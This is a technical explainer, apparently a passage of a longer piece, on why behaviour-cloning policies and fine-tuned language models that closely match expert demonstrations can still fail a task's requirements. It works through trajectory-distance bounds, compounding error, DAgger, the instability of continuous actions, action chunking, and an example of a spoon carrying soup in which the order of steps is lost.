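# Why closely matching expert demonstrations can still fail a task's logical requirements

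## What does it mean to match demonstrations and to complete a task?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Few people could write down, in code or as a numerical reward, everything that makes a grip secure, but many can steer a robot arm through a pick-up while a computer records the motion. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the method from self-driving cars and helicopter flight to text generation. They also note that the learner receives no reward. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, a system tries actions and is rewarded for good ones. An imitator has to learn what the task requires from the recordings alone.

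A demonstration is a recorded example of the expert doing the task, such as a robot motion, a drive, or a written solution. A policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that chooses the next action from what the system has observed so far. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt, whether by the expert or the policy. A rollout is an attempt in which the policy acts for itself, so that its own actions determine what it observes next.

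### Behaviour cloning, step by step

Behaviour cloning is the most direct form of imitation learning. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the situation recorded at each moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a four-step procedure. The experiment in Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) illustrates these steps with a task in which a low-cost arm has to pick up a green ball lying among two red decoys and drop it in a basket.

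1. Collect demonstrations. A person steered the arm through the task 225 times. Thirty times a second, a computer stored the images from two cameras, the positions of the arm's six joints and the command the person gave.
2. Choose a model. Here it is a neural network that takes in the images and joint positions and returns joint commands.
3. Choose a loss, which is a number for how far the network's command lies from the person's. Squared error and absolute error are common choices.
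4. Minimise the loss. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, over many passes through the recordings, to bring the average loss down.

Suppose the person sent the elbow joint to position 40 at one frame and the network's output is 43. The absolute error is 3, so the optimiser adjusts the parameters to bring that output closer to 40, then does the same for other frames. Cowling describes the policy as learning to answer the question "what did the demonstrator do next?", and none of the four steps refers to the ball or the basket.

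A large network can score well on its training frames by memorising them. Researchers therefore set some demonstrations aside and measure the policy's prediction error on those, which is called the held-out error or validation error. Cowling set aside 25 of the 225 demonstrations. These 25 contain 13,372 frames in total and last roughly 18 seconds each.

### The same procedure with tokens as actions

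A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one and adds it to the text. To adapt a general model to a particular job, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, explains that each training example raises the probability of the next token the expert wrote.

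This is equivalent to behaviour cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) define the correspondence exactly in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The model is the policy, and the prompt is the starting state. Each new token is an action, and its only effect is to add that token to the text. Every later state is therefore the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and a finished answer completes a trajectory.

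Suppose the prompt is "What is 12 × 3 + 4?" and the demonstrated answer is "12 × 3 = 36, so the total is 40." When training reaches "36", the state is the prompt followed by "12 × 3 =". If the model gives "36" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The loss at each position depends only on the probability of the expert's token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) defines the training target as a distribution with probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on all others. The target probability is therefore zero both for a harmless "hence" in place of "so" and for a false "41" in place of "40".

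Text generation is simpler than robot control in one respect, because appending a token always works, whereas a robot that is told to close its gripper may fail to grasp the ball.

### Measures of closeness

For robots the usual measure is the average gap between the policy's actions and the expert's. Many robot policies predict a short run of actions at once and carry out part of it before they take in new images, so the average runs over frames, over the steps in each run and over joints. Cowling's mean absolute error is

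$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\hat{a}_i-a_i\right|$$

where each $i$ stands for one joint at one step of the run predicted from one frame, $M$ is the number of such combinations, $a_i$ is the expert's action and $\hat{a}_i$ the policy's. Only the steps that the robot would execute before it plans again count. Mean squared error replaces each absolute gap with its square, which gives large mistakes more weight:

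$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat{a}_i-a_i\right)^2$$

*WorldToken* (2026), a study of robot policies on simulated household tasks, reports the square root of such an average. Its robot takes twelve command values at a time, including values for arm translation, arm rotation, the gripper and base movement. The reported figure combines all twelve, so it has no single physical unit.

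A network's training loss can measure something other than the error in its actions. Three of the four kinds of policy in Cowling's experiment learn by repairing deliberately corrupted copies of demonstrated actions, and their loss measures how well they repair them. Cowling therefore had to compute the error of the final actions separately to compare the policies on one scale.

For language models the standard measure is cross-entropy per token. With prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$, it is

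$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. In words, it is the average surprise of the model at the expert's next token. It reaches zero only if the model gives every demonstrated token a probability of 1.

Other measures compare whole trajectories. Two people can trace the same path at different speeds, and a frame-by-frame comparison would charge them for the timing. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the two sequences until they line up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining gaps. The Fréchet distance also looks for the best alignment, but reports the largest gap instead of the sum. For trajectories with states $s_i$ and $s'_j$, and with $W$ ranging over the alignments that keep both sequences in order,

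$$d_{\mathrm{DTW}} = \min_{W}\sum_{(i,j)\in W}\lVert s_i-s'_j\rVert, \qquad d_{\mathrm{F}} = \min_{W}\max_{(i,j)\in W}\lVert s_i-s'_j\rVert$$

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) uses the first to judge how closely artificial agents' movements resemble people's. *Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models* (2024) uses the second instead because it suits the shapes of handwriting.

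A policy that chooses at random among several actions produces a spread of trajectories, and theorists compare that spread with the expert's. Rohatgi and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, whose square is

$$D_H^2 = \sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P^{\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P^{E}(\tau)}\right)^2$$

when the possible trajectories $\tau$ can be listed. Here $P^{\pi}$ and $P^{E}$ are the probabilities with which the policy and the expert produce each one. The sum is zero if the two produce every trajectory equally often, and 2 if they never produce the same one.

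### Task requirements

A task requirement is a condition that a trajectory $\tau$ either meets or does not meet. It can be written as a function $\varphi(\tau)$ that equals 1 if the trajectory meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, define a specification this way, as a set of acceptable trajectories. Their example is a robot on a grid of coloured tiles that stand for water, lava, drying spots and chargers. For text, Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested language models on 36 types of writing instruction. Each verdict came from a verifier, a program that checks the output against the requirement.

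| Kind of requirement | Robot on the grid | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| Final condition | The robot reaches a charger. | The finished text has exactly three paragraphs. |
| Order of steps | If the robot has stepped in water, it visits a drying tile before it recharges. | Each sentence is longer than the one before it. |
| Prohibition | The robot never touches lava. | The letter "e" appears nowhere. |

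A requirement is defined over the whole trajectory, not just its last state, because the order of steps matters. A robot standing on a charger may have dried itself first or recharged while wet, and its final position is the same either way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that a checker needs two extra bits of memory to tell these cases apart, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has already recharged while wet. Similarly, a robot that crossed the lava can end up in the same position as one that didn't.

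Most tasks impose several requirements at once. The combined requirement is then the minimum of the separate ones,

$$\varphi(\tau)=\min\{\varphi_1(\tau),\dots,\varphi_K(\tau)\}$$

and a single 0 makes the whole 0.

The conditions for completing a physical task concern the state of the world, not how the motion looks. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The gripper may close without securing the cup. Even if every motion goes well, the cup may still be dirty, so cleanliness needs a separate observable test. Judging such outcomes takes some care. An audit of the 1,340 rollouts that Cowling's data come from corrected 27 outcome labels after a check of the camera recordings.

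### Scoring on recordings and scoring in execution

The success rate of a policy is the share of its rollouts that meet all the task requirements. It differs from held-out error in its verdict, which is yes or no, and also in the states on which it rests:

$$\text{held-out error}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}\left[\ell\big(\pi(s),a^{E}(s)\big)\right],\qquad \text{success rate}=\Pr_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\varphi(\tau)=1\right]$$

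Here $\ell$ is the chosen error and $a^{E}(s)$ is the expert's action in state $s$. The states on the left come from the expert's recordings, while those on the right come from running the policy in its environment.

To score a policy on a recording, a program gives the policy a frame from a held-out demonstration, measures how far its action is from the expert's, and discards the action. The next frame comes from the recording regardless of what the policy chose. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes this as measuring each robot action's error against a static trajectory. If the policy's command at frame 100 would have knocked the ball off the board, frame 101 still shows the ball in place.

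During a rollout, a policy must act from the state its earlier actions produced, because nobody resets the scene to match the demonstration. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the left, the policy must choose its next action from a camera image that shows the arm there. Small mistakes can therefore lead the policy into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where its mistakes grow. This is called compounding error. The same difference exists for language models, since cross-entropy scoring tests how well a model predicts each token from the expert's preceding tokens, but a model writing an answer predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

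Some failures never appear in the recorded demonstrations. In Cowling's experiment, the most common of these was that the arm never left its resting pose. The demonstrator always moved, so no held-out demonstration could show this failure.

A measure of similarity to a demonstration doesn't show whether the policy completed the task, even if it is computed by running the policy. For example, dynamic time warping can compare a demonstration with the states a policy reached on its own, but it only gives a distance between them. A policy can also complete the task without matching a demonstration. *WorldToken* counts any trajectory that passes the final check as successful, including alternative solutions and recoveries that no demonstration contains.

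### Graded closeness and all-or-nothing completion

The usual measures of how closely a policy matches demonstrations average its errors over steps. A policy that is slightly off at every frame can receive the same score as one that is badly off at a few, even if those few decide the outcome. A task, however, is either completed or not. In Vasileva's tests, a 48-word text written in response to an instruction for 50 words scores about 0.96 on a graded scale but fails the requirement. The average success rate per requirement can also be much higher than the rate of meeting all of them. When a prompt contained eight instructions, the models met each one about 41% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of cases.

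Robot tasks show the same sensitivity. In one *WorldToken* task, the robot sorts blocks and then presses a button. The verdict changed when the distance the button went down differed by millimetres, although the sorting was largely intact.

Closeness to demonstrations can still be a useful guide to success. Across the 50 policies that *WorldToken* trained on its household tasks, error on held-out demonstrations and success rate had a rank correlation of −0.98, where −1 would mean that ranking the policies by error exactly reverses their ranking by success. Cowling found the opposite when comparing different kinds of policy. The policy with the lowest held-out error put the ball in the basket in only 3 of 110 rollouts on the robot. Its error was lower partly because its test was easier, covering 24 steps of predicted motion at a time while one rival's covered 100. But its predictions on the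 recordings were still close to what the demonstrator did.

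## Does a close match guarantee success?

Whether a close match guarantees success depends on how the match is measured. If a policy trained by behaviour cloning produces whole trajectories with nearly the same probabilities as the expert, its success rate must be nearly the same too, whatever the task requires. A small average error per step gives a weaker guarantee, which weakens further as the task gets longer. When actions are continuous, such as joint positions, the policy can be very accurate on the expert's recordings and still fail badly in execution, even in an environment that damps disturbances.

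### Distance between whole trajectories

The distance that gives the guarantee is total variation. For the clone's distribution $P^{\pi}$ and the expert's distribution $P^{E}$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi},P^{E})=\frac12\sum_{\tau}\left|P^{\pi}(\tau)-P^{E}(\tau)\right|=\max_{A}\left|P^{\pi}(A)-P^{E}(A)\right|$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of trajectories. It is 0 if the two produce every trajectory equally often and 1 if they have no trajectory in common. By the right-hand form, it is also the largest difference in probability that any yes-or-no question about a trajectory can reveal. "Did this attempt meet all the task requirements?" is such a question, so

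$$\left|\Pr_{\tau\sim\pi}[\varphi(\tau)=1]-\Pr_{\tau\sim E}[\varphi(\tau)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi},P^{E})$$

If the expert completes the task 90% of the time and the distance is 0.03, the clone succeeds in 87% to 93% of its rollouts. This holds however complex the requirement is, even if nobody has written it down. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same inequality in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* for answers that earn any score between 0 and 1.

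A close match guarantees success only relative to the expert's own success rate. If the expert fails 10% of the time, a clone that matches its distribution exactly also fails 10% of the time, because it copies the expert's failures.

### Adding up the steps

Nobody can measure this distance directly on a long task because almost every trajectory occurs only once. Recordings can be used to make comparisons at single steps, and the trajectory distance can be derived from those comparisons with a short argument.

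Let the clone and the expert start in the same state and draw their actions with shared random numbers, arranged so that the actions coincide as often as possible. In a state $s$ they then differ with probability exactly $\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^{E}(\cdot\mid s))$, where $\pi^{E}$ is the expert's policy. As long as they have agreed at every step, they are in the same state, and it is a state the expert reached alone. The chance that their first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most the average distance over the expert's states at that step. Adding this up over the $T$ steps gives

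$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi},P^{E})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim E}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi^{E}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The right side of the bound includes only the expert's states, even though a clone that departs from the expert ends up in states the expert never visited. The argument already counts the first disagreement as a complete loss, so nothing that happens afterwards can make the bound worse. A clone that departs from the expert once in 1,000 steps on average has a trajectory distance of at most 0.05 on a 50-step task. On a 1,000-step task the bound is 1, which every pair of policies satisfies.

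### What 0.001 nats per token is worth

For language models the natural per-step measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability and the clone's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{E}\,\|\,P^{\pi})=\sum_{\tau}P^{E}(\tau)\log\frac{P^{E}(\tau)}{P^{\pi}(\tau)}$$

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm turns it into a sum, and the divergence between whole texts equals the sum of the divergences at each token on the expert's texts. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into total variation:

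$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi},P^{E})\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{E}\,\|\,P^{\pi})}$$

Take an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token, which is a very close match.

| Length of the answer | Total divergence | Largest possible difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.02 nats | 0.10 |
| 200 tokens | 0.2 nats | 0.32 |
| 2,000 tokens | 2 nats | 1.00 |

At 2,000 tokens, the inequality no longer rules out a clone that always fails, even when the expert is flawless. To bring the bound back to 0.1, the divergence per token would have to shrink a hundredfold, to 0.00001 nats.

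The clone may still succeed when the bound is 1, because the 2 nats may come entirely from choices between synonyms, which don't affect whether the answer is right. They may also come entirely from one token that the answer depends on. Suppose the expert always writes that token, and the clone gives it a probability of 0.135 but matches the expert everywhere else. The divergence at that token is −ln 0.135, or 2 nats. The average over the text is still 0.001 nats per token, but the clone is right only 13.5% of the time.

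Held-out cross-entropy is the sum of this divergence and the expert's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. A cross-entropy of 0.8 nats per token could consist of 0.799 nats of variety in the expert's wording and 0.001 nats of error by the clone, or the clone's error could make up much more of it. A developer can compute the divergence directly if the expert is another language model whose probabilities are available, but not if the expert is a human.

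### Compounding error

The classic analysis of how small errors grow comes from Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who in 2010 considered tasks that charge a cost of up to 1 at every step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states in the expert's trajectories. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{E})+T^2\varepsilon$$

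One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps left after a mistake, when the clone may be in unfamiliar states and incur the maximum loss at every step.

*Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* gives a three-state example in which, for a given average error on the demonstrations, the clone's expected cost grows with the square of the number of steps, $T$. The expert starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there at no cost. A wrong action in state 1 leads to state 3, which has a cost of 1 per step and appears in no demonstration, so the clone never sees how to leave it. With $T=100$, state 1 accounts for 1% of the expert's recorded steps. A clone that errs there 10% of the time, and nowhere else on the recordings, has an average error of 0.001. When the clone is run, it enters state 3 in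 10% of rollouts and incurs that state's cost on nearly all the remaining steps, so its expected cost is about 10 instead of 0.

When an attempt is judged only on whether it succeeds, mistakes after the first fatal one add no further loss. Foster and colleagues give a general bound of $R\,T\varepsilon$, up to a constant, where $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. For a pass-or-fail task, $R=1$, so the bound is $T\varepsilon$. This agrees with the sum over steps above. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps can lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

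### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

State 3 does its damage because the demonstrations never go there. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in 2011, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would take there.
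4. Add the labelled states to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

After a few rounds, the data include the clone's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. Collecting this data requires an expert to be available during training. In robotics, that is usually a person who steers or corrects the machine in every round.

How much this helps depends on whether there is a way out. Foster and colleagues express this through a recoverability parameter,

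$$\mu=\max_{s,a,t}\left(Q^{E}_t(s,\pi^{E}(s))-Q^{E}_t(s,a)\right)_{+}$$

where $Q^{E}_t(s,a)$ is the expected remaining reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and the expert acts from then on. The subscript $+$ sets negative values to zero. For a task with a single verdict at the end, $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can lower the expert's own chance of completing the task. If $n$ is the number of training episodes and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, DAgger's guaranteed shortfall in reward is of order $\mu T\log|\Pi|/n$. The standard guarantee for cloning has $R$ in place of $\mu$.

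DAgger has a large advantage when an arm drifts a centimetre, because the arm can move back and $\mu$ is therefore small. But an arm cannot undo dropping and breaking a glass, so in that case $\mu=R=1$, and labels for what to do after the glass breaks do not improve the guarantee.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, these results supported the view that cloning must do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the problem came from the loss used in the analysis, which counts wrong actions. Language models and many other clones instead minimise the negative log-probability of the expert's action. Summed over a trajectory, this log loss is the negative log-probability of all the expert's choices in it, so minimising it means choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most probable.

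Standard statistics for that kind of estimate bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's trajectories and the expert's by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, however long each one is. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues derive from this that

$$J(\pi^{E})-J(\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

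where $J$ now stands for expected reward. The length $T$ has disappeared. The decisive step in the proof concerns the probability that clone and expert disagree anywhere along a trajectory. It comes out the same whether the states are the expert's or the clone's, since the two visit identical states until they first disagree. There is no conflict with Ross and Bagnell, who start from an average error per step. In the three-state example, the probability of disagreeing anywhere is 0.1, a hundred times the average.

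With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 on a pass-or-fail task, whether it takes 50 steps or 5,000. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the same formula requires nearly two billion demonstrations. The formula is useful for showing how the error scales, and experiments support that scaling. Foster and colleagues cloned experts on a simulated walking robot, over tasks of 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game, over 50 to 300 steps. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall did not grow with task length, and in the game it shrank slightly.

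The result depends on several assumptions. The total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is, as it does with a pass-or-fail verdict. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because separate parameters for each step would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $T$. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, a condition called realisability. If the expert's choices involve randomness, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

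Under realisability, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the expert beats log-loss cloning across all classes of policies. But practitioners often find that methods in which the learner acts and the expert responds do better. One explanation is that realisability fails. A person steering a robot remembers what happened a second ago, while the clone may see only the current image, and a small language model may be unable to represent a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even if the best policy the learner can represent lies at a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, log loss can select one at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2T$. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$ and $T=500$ tokens, training can produce a policy far from the expert even though the learner could represent a nearly perfect one.

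Neither more data nor a different per-token loss fixes this, because every objective that sums a loss over tokens incurs a factor of order $T$ in the worst case. An estimator that compares whole sequences avoids this factor, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently on realistic models. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a more favourable result by Xu and colleagues from the same year. When error is measured by KL divergence, ordinary cross-entropy training comes within a constant factor of the best available model, although the error from limited data scales with a boundedness factor. The paper's own guarantees also depend on limits to likelihood ratios that may grow with the task, so a formula without $T$ does not prove that length is harmless.

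Another explanation is that the expert makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that at each step, with probability $\eta$, the expert's action comes from a noise distribution. The learner should do as well as the expert would without the noise. At $\eta=0.02$, fewer than 2% of 200-step demonstrations are free of noise. Once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of a demonstration, any method that learns from recordings alone needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with $T$.

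Querying the noisy expert in states the learner reaches reduces this to polynomial growth. The learner rolls out its policy without the noise, so a bad answer spoils the label for one state but doesn't affect the rest of the trajectory. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, this training clearly beat cloning when the expert was very noisy and performed about as well when the expert was clean. That fits the guarantee for total variation, since the clone matches its expert, including the expert's mistakes.

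### Continuous actions

All these results require the clone to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. A language model can do that because it picks from a finite vocabulary, but a robot arm cannot, because its positions vary continuously. The total variation distance between two deterministic policies is 1 in any state where their actions differ, however small the difference. It is therefore 1 even if the expert moves the elbow to position 40 and the clone moves it to 40.001.

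In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) analyze a learner that has to recover a function with slope at most 1 from $n$ exact samples. Its typical error can shrink to $1/n$, but its probability of hitting the right value exactly stays at zero. A distance that counts only exact matches is therefore 1 at every step, and summing it over steps gives no useful bound on the error.

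Closeness then has to mean a small gap in size, and the hope is that small gaps have small effects. Simchowitz and colleagues grant the learner an environment in which this looks certain. In a stable system of the kind they consider, the influence of any disturbance dies away exponentially. For two runs with states $x_t,x'_t$ and actions $u_t,u'_t$,

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert,\qquad \rho<1$$

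They require this of both the environment alone and the environment with the expert in control. They also assume that the expert is smooth and deterministic and that the recordings are noiseless.

Even so, they construct a family of tasks in which the achievable error on the expert's states, $\varepsilon_n$, shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, while the error in execution is at least of order

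$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

on some task in the family. Here $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the clone's policy may be. The factor $1.05^{T}$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including those that try to infer a reward first, as long as the policy they return is "simple". A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and has random variation (if any) of the same shape in every state.

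The proof turns on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a sideways coordinate $x$ and a second coordinate $y$, and in the recordings that matter $x$ is always zero. With one choice of the constants, the sideways coordinate changes as follows:

$$\text{system A: } x_{t+1}=1.5\,x_t+0.75\,y_t+u_t,\qquad \text{system B: } x_{t+1}=-0.875\,x_t+0.75\,y_t+u_t$$

Both experts respond to $y$ with $-0.75y$, and a faithful clone learns to do the same. No recording contains the rest of the response, $u=ax$, which corrects a sideways deviation. The expert in system A uses $a=-1.5$ and the expert in system B uses $a=0.875$, and each value removes the deviation in one step in its own system.

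If a clone picks $a=-1.5$ and the system is B, every deviation grows by a factor of 2.375 per step. The safest compromise, $a=-0.3125$, still gives a factor of about 1.19 in both systems. Some small error elsewhere in the task always causes a first deviation, and at 1.19 per step, a deviation of 0.001 grows to roughly 1 within 40 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe, because the interaction between $x$ and $y$ damps the deviation in system A. The clone breaks that interaction by copying the expert's response to $y$.

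When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a policy by ordinary behavior cloning on a system built this way, its validation loss fell throughout training, but it performed worse and worse when executed. Random actions did better than any of the trained policies. They also prove a stronger result for systems that are unstable without the expert's control. In these systems, the error can grow as $2^{T}$, up to a ceiling, whatever algorithm or policy is used.

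These worst cases show that some tasks behave this way, not that most do. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its cloned policies performed no worse as the task got longer.

### Ways around the exponential bound

Each assumption behind the bound for stable systems suggests a way to avoid it. One way is action chunking, in which the clone executes several predicted actions before observing the environment again. During that sequence, the clone cannot react wrongly to its own drift, and a stable environment damps the drift.

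Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, avoid the problem in a different way. The distribution of their actions can change shape from state to state, so they are not limited to one correction. In a one-dimensional version of the puzzle, a policy that chooses between the two opposite corrections with equal probability has a one-half chance of removing the deviation at each step. The chance that it is still off course after ten steps is about one in a thousand, although in those rare cases the deviation has grown a great deal.

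Plain cloning still avoids exponential error growth, even when the system is unstable without the expert, if the demonstrations cover enough nearby states. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert corrects small deviations. This supplies much of what DAgger collects, without bringing the expert back for each round. They also prove that long enough action chunks prevent exponential error growth if the environment is stable by itself.

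Developers can also round each continuous action to one of a finite set of values, which makes exact agreement possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the error then grows at most with the square of the task's length, given a stability condition on the dynamics and a smoothness condition on the rounded policies. A model-based addition to the method removes the need for the smoothness condition. However, Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding introduces its own error, which can compound exponentially.

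Chunking is standard in robotics, but researchers disagree about why it works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a policy that makes a new decision at every step but uses an observation several steps old. This delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary clone, so it doesn't shorten the task. In the paper's analysis, it still reduces compounding error as much as chunking does, because the robot had drifted less at the time of the older observation. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on 90 simulated household tasks and on a precise assembly task.

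| Task | Current observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A delay recovers all of the gain from chunking on the household tasks, but only half of it on the assembly task. Picking the delay at random at each step recovers most of the other half. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also behaves like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, because it learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages.

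They found another cause in the demonstrations themselves. People opening a drawer often pause when they reach the handle. A policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so it mixes waiting and pulling at the wrong moments. This is more a failure of realisability than of stability. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise attributes only part of the benefit of open-loop execution to compounding error. Compounding error had a large effect on the best number of actions to execute before looking again when there were just 100 demonstrations, but above 200, adding data changed that number only modestly.

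### Success without a match

If a clone's trajectories are distributed almost like the expert's, it will succeed about as often as the expert, but it can also do so without a close match. If an expert always begins a proof with "Let" and a clone always begins with "Suppose", their total variation distance is 1, yet both may be right every time.

Joshi and colleagues show that matching the expert can be impossible even when success is trivial. If there are infinitely many questions and every answer to each is correct, a learner succeeds without any demonstrations. But no number of demonstrations would let it reproduce the expert's preferences among the answers, because those preferences can differ arbitrarily on questions it has not seen.

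They also show that training for likelihood can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. Under the first, only 0 is ever correct, and under the second, both answers always are. The first rule is the true one, so the expert always answers 0, which fits both rules. A learner that considers all policies compatible with either rule and picks one that makes the demonstrations most likely must answer 0 on the questions it has seen, but it can answer 1 on every new one. If nearly all the questions it gets are new, its success rate can be close to zero.

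Joshi and colleagues propose instead learning which answers are acceptable and ignoring how often the expert gives each one. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one, gives each rule a weight of 1, and always chooses the answer whose accepting rules have the highest total weight. It then sees a correct answer from the expert, but never finds out whether its own was correct. It discards every rule that rejects the expert's answer, then doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer. In the example, it answers 0 from the start because both rules accept 0 and only one accepts 1.

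Under this procedure, the total weight never rises, while the weight of the true rule doubles with each mistake. The learner therefore makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With 1,024 candidate rules, it makes at most ten mistakes, regardless of how many correct answers each question has or which of them the expert prefers.

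## How can a motion resemble the demonstrations and still break the task's order?

A motion can follow a recorded path closely, end in the right place and still fail because the robot missed a step. *Temporal Logic Imitation* (Wang, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with a robot arm that has to move soup from one bowl to another with a spoon. The spoon must touch the soup, fill, carry the soup and reach the second bowl, in that order.

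### An empty spoon at the right bowl

The policy they started from has a strong guarantee: wherever the spoon is, it will get to the second bowl. It is a dynamical system, which assigns a velocity to every pose $x$ of the spoon:

$$\dot{x}=f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k(x)\,(A_kx+b_k)$$

Each term is a simple motion towards the goal $x^*$, and the weights $\gamma_k$ blend these motions to follow the demonstrated curve. Training fits the terms to the demonstrations, with the constraint that $V(x)=(x-x^*)^{\top}P(x-x^*)$, a stretched version of the squared distance to the goal, must fall along every path. If someone pushes the arm aside, $V$ rises for a moment and then falls again until the spoon reaches the goal.

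This guarantee covers only the spoon's pose. If someone tips the spoon halfway and the soup falls out, the policy levels the spoon again and carries it empty to the bowl. A level spoon has the same pose whether it is full or empty, so the policy cannot detect the spill from its input.

### Modes, and why subgoals don't enforce them

To describe what went wrong, Wang and colleagues divide the task into modes. A mode is the set of all configurations of the robot and its surroundings that give the same sensor reading. Three yes-or-no sensors are enough for the soup task.

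| Mode | Spoon touches soup ($r$) | Soup on spoon ($s$) | Spoon at second bowl ($t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, reaching | no | no | no |
| $b$, scooping | yes | no | no |
| $c$, transporting | no | yes | no |
| $d$, done | no | no | yes |

Every successful demonstration passes through modes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in order. Wang and colleagues tried to preserve this order by cutting the recordings wherever a sensor changes, training one policy per piece, and giving each policy the start of the next mode as its goal. They tested this on a two-dimensional version of the task, with the spoon's orientation and its distance from the soup as coordinates, and some rollouts still left a mode too early.

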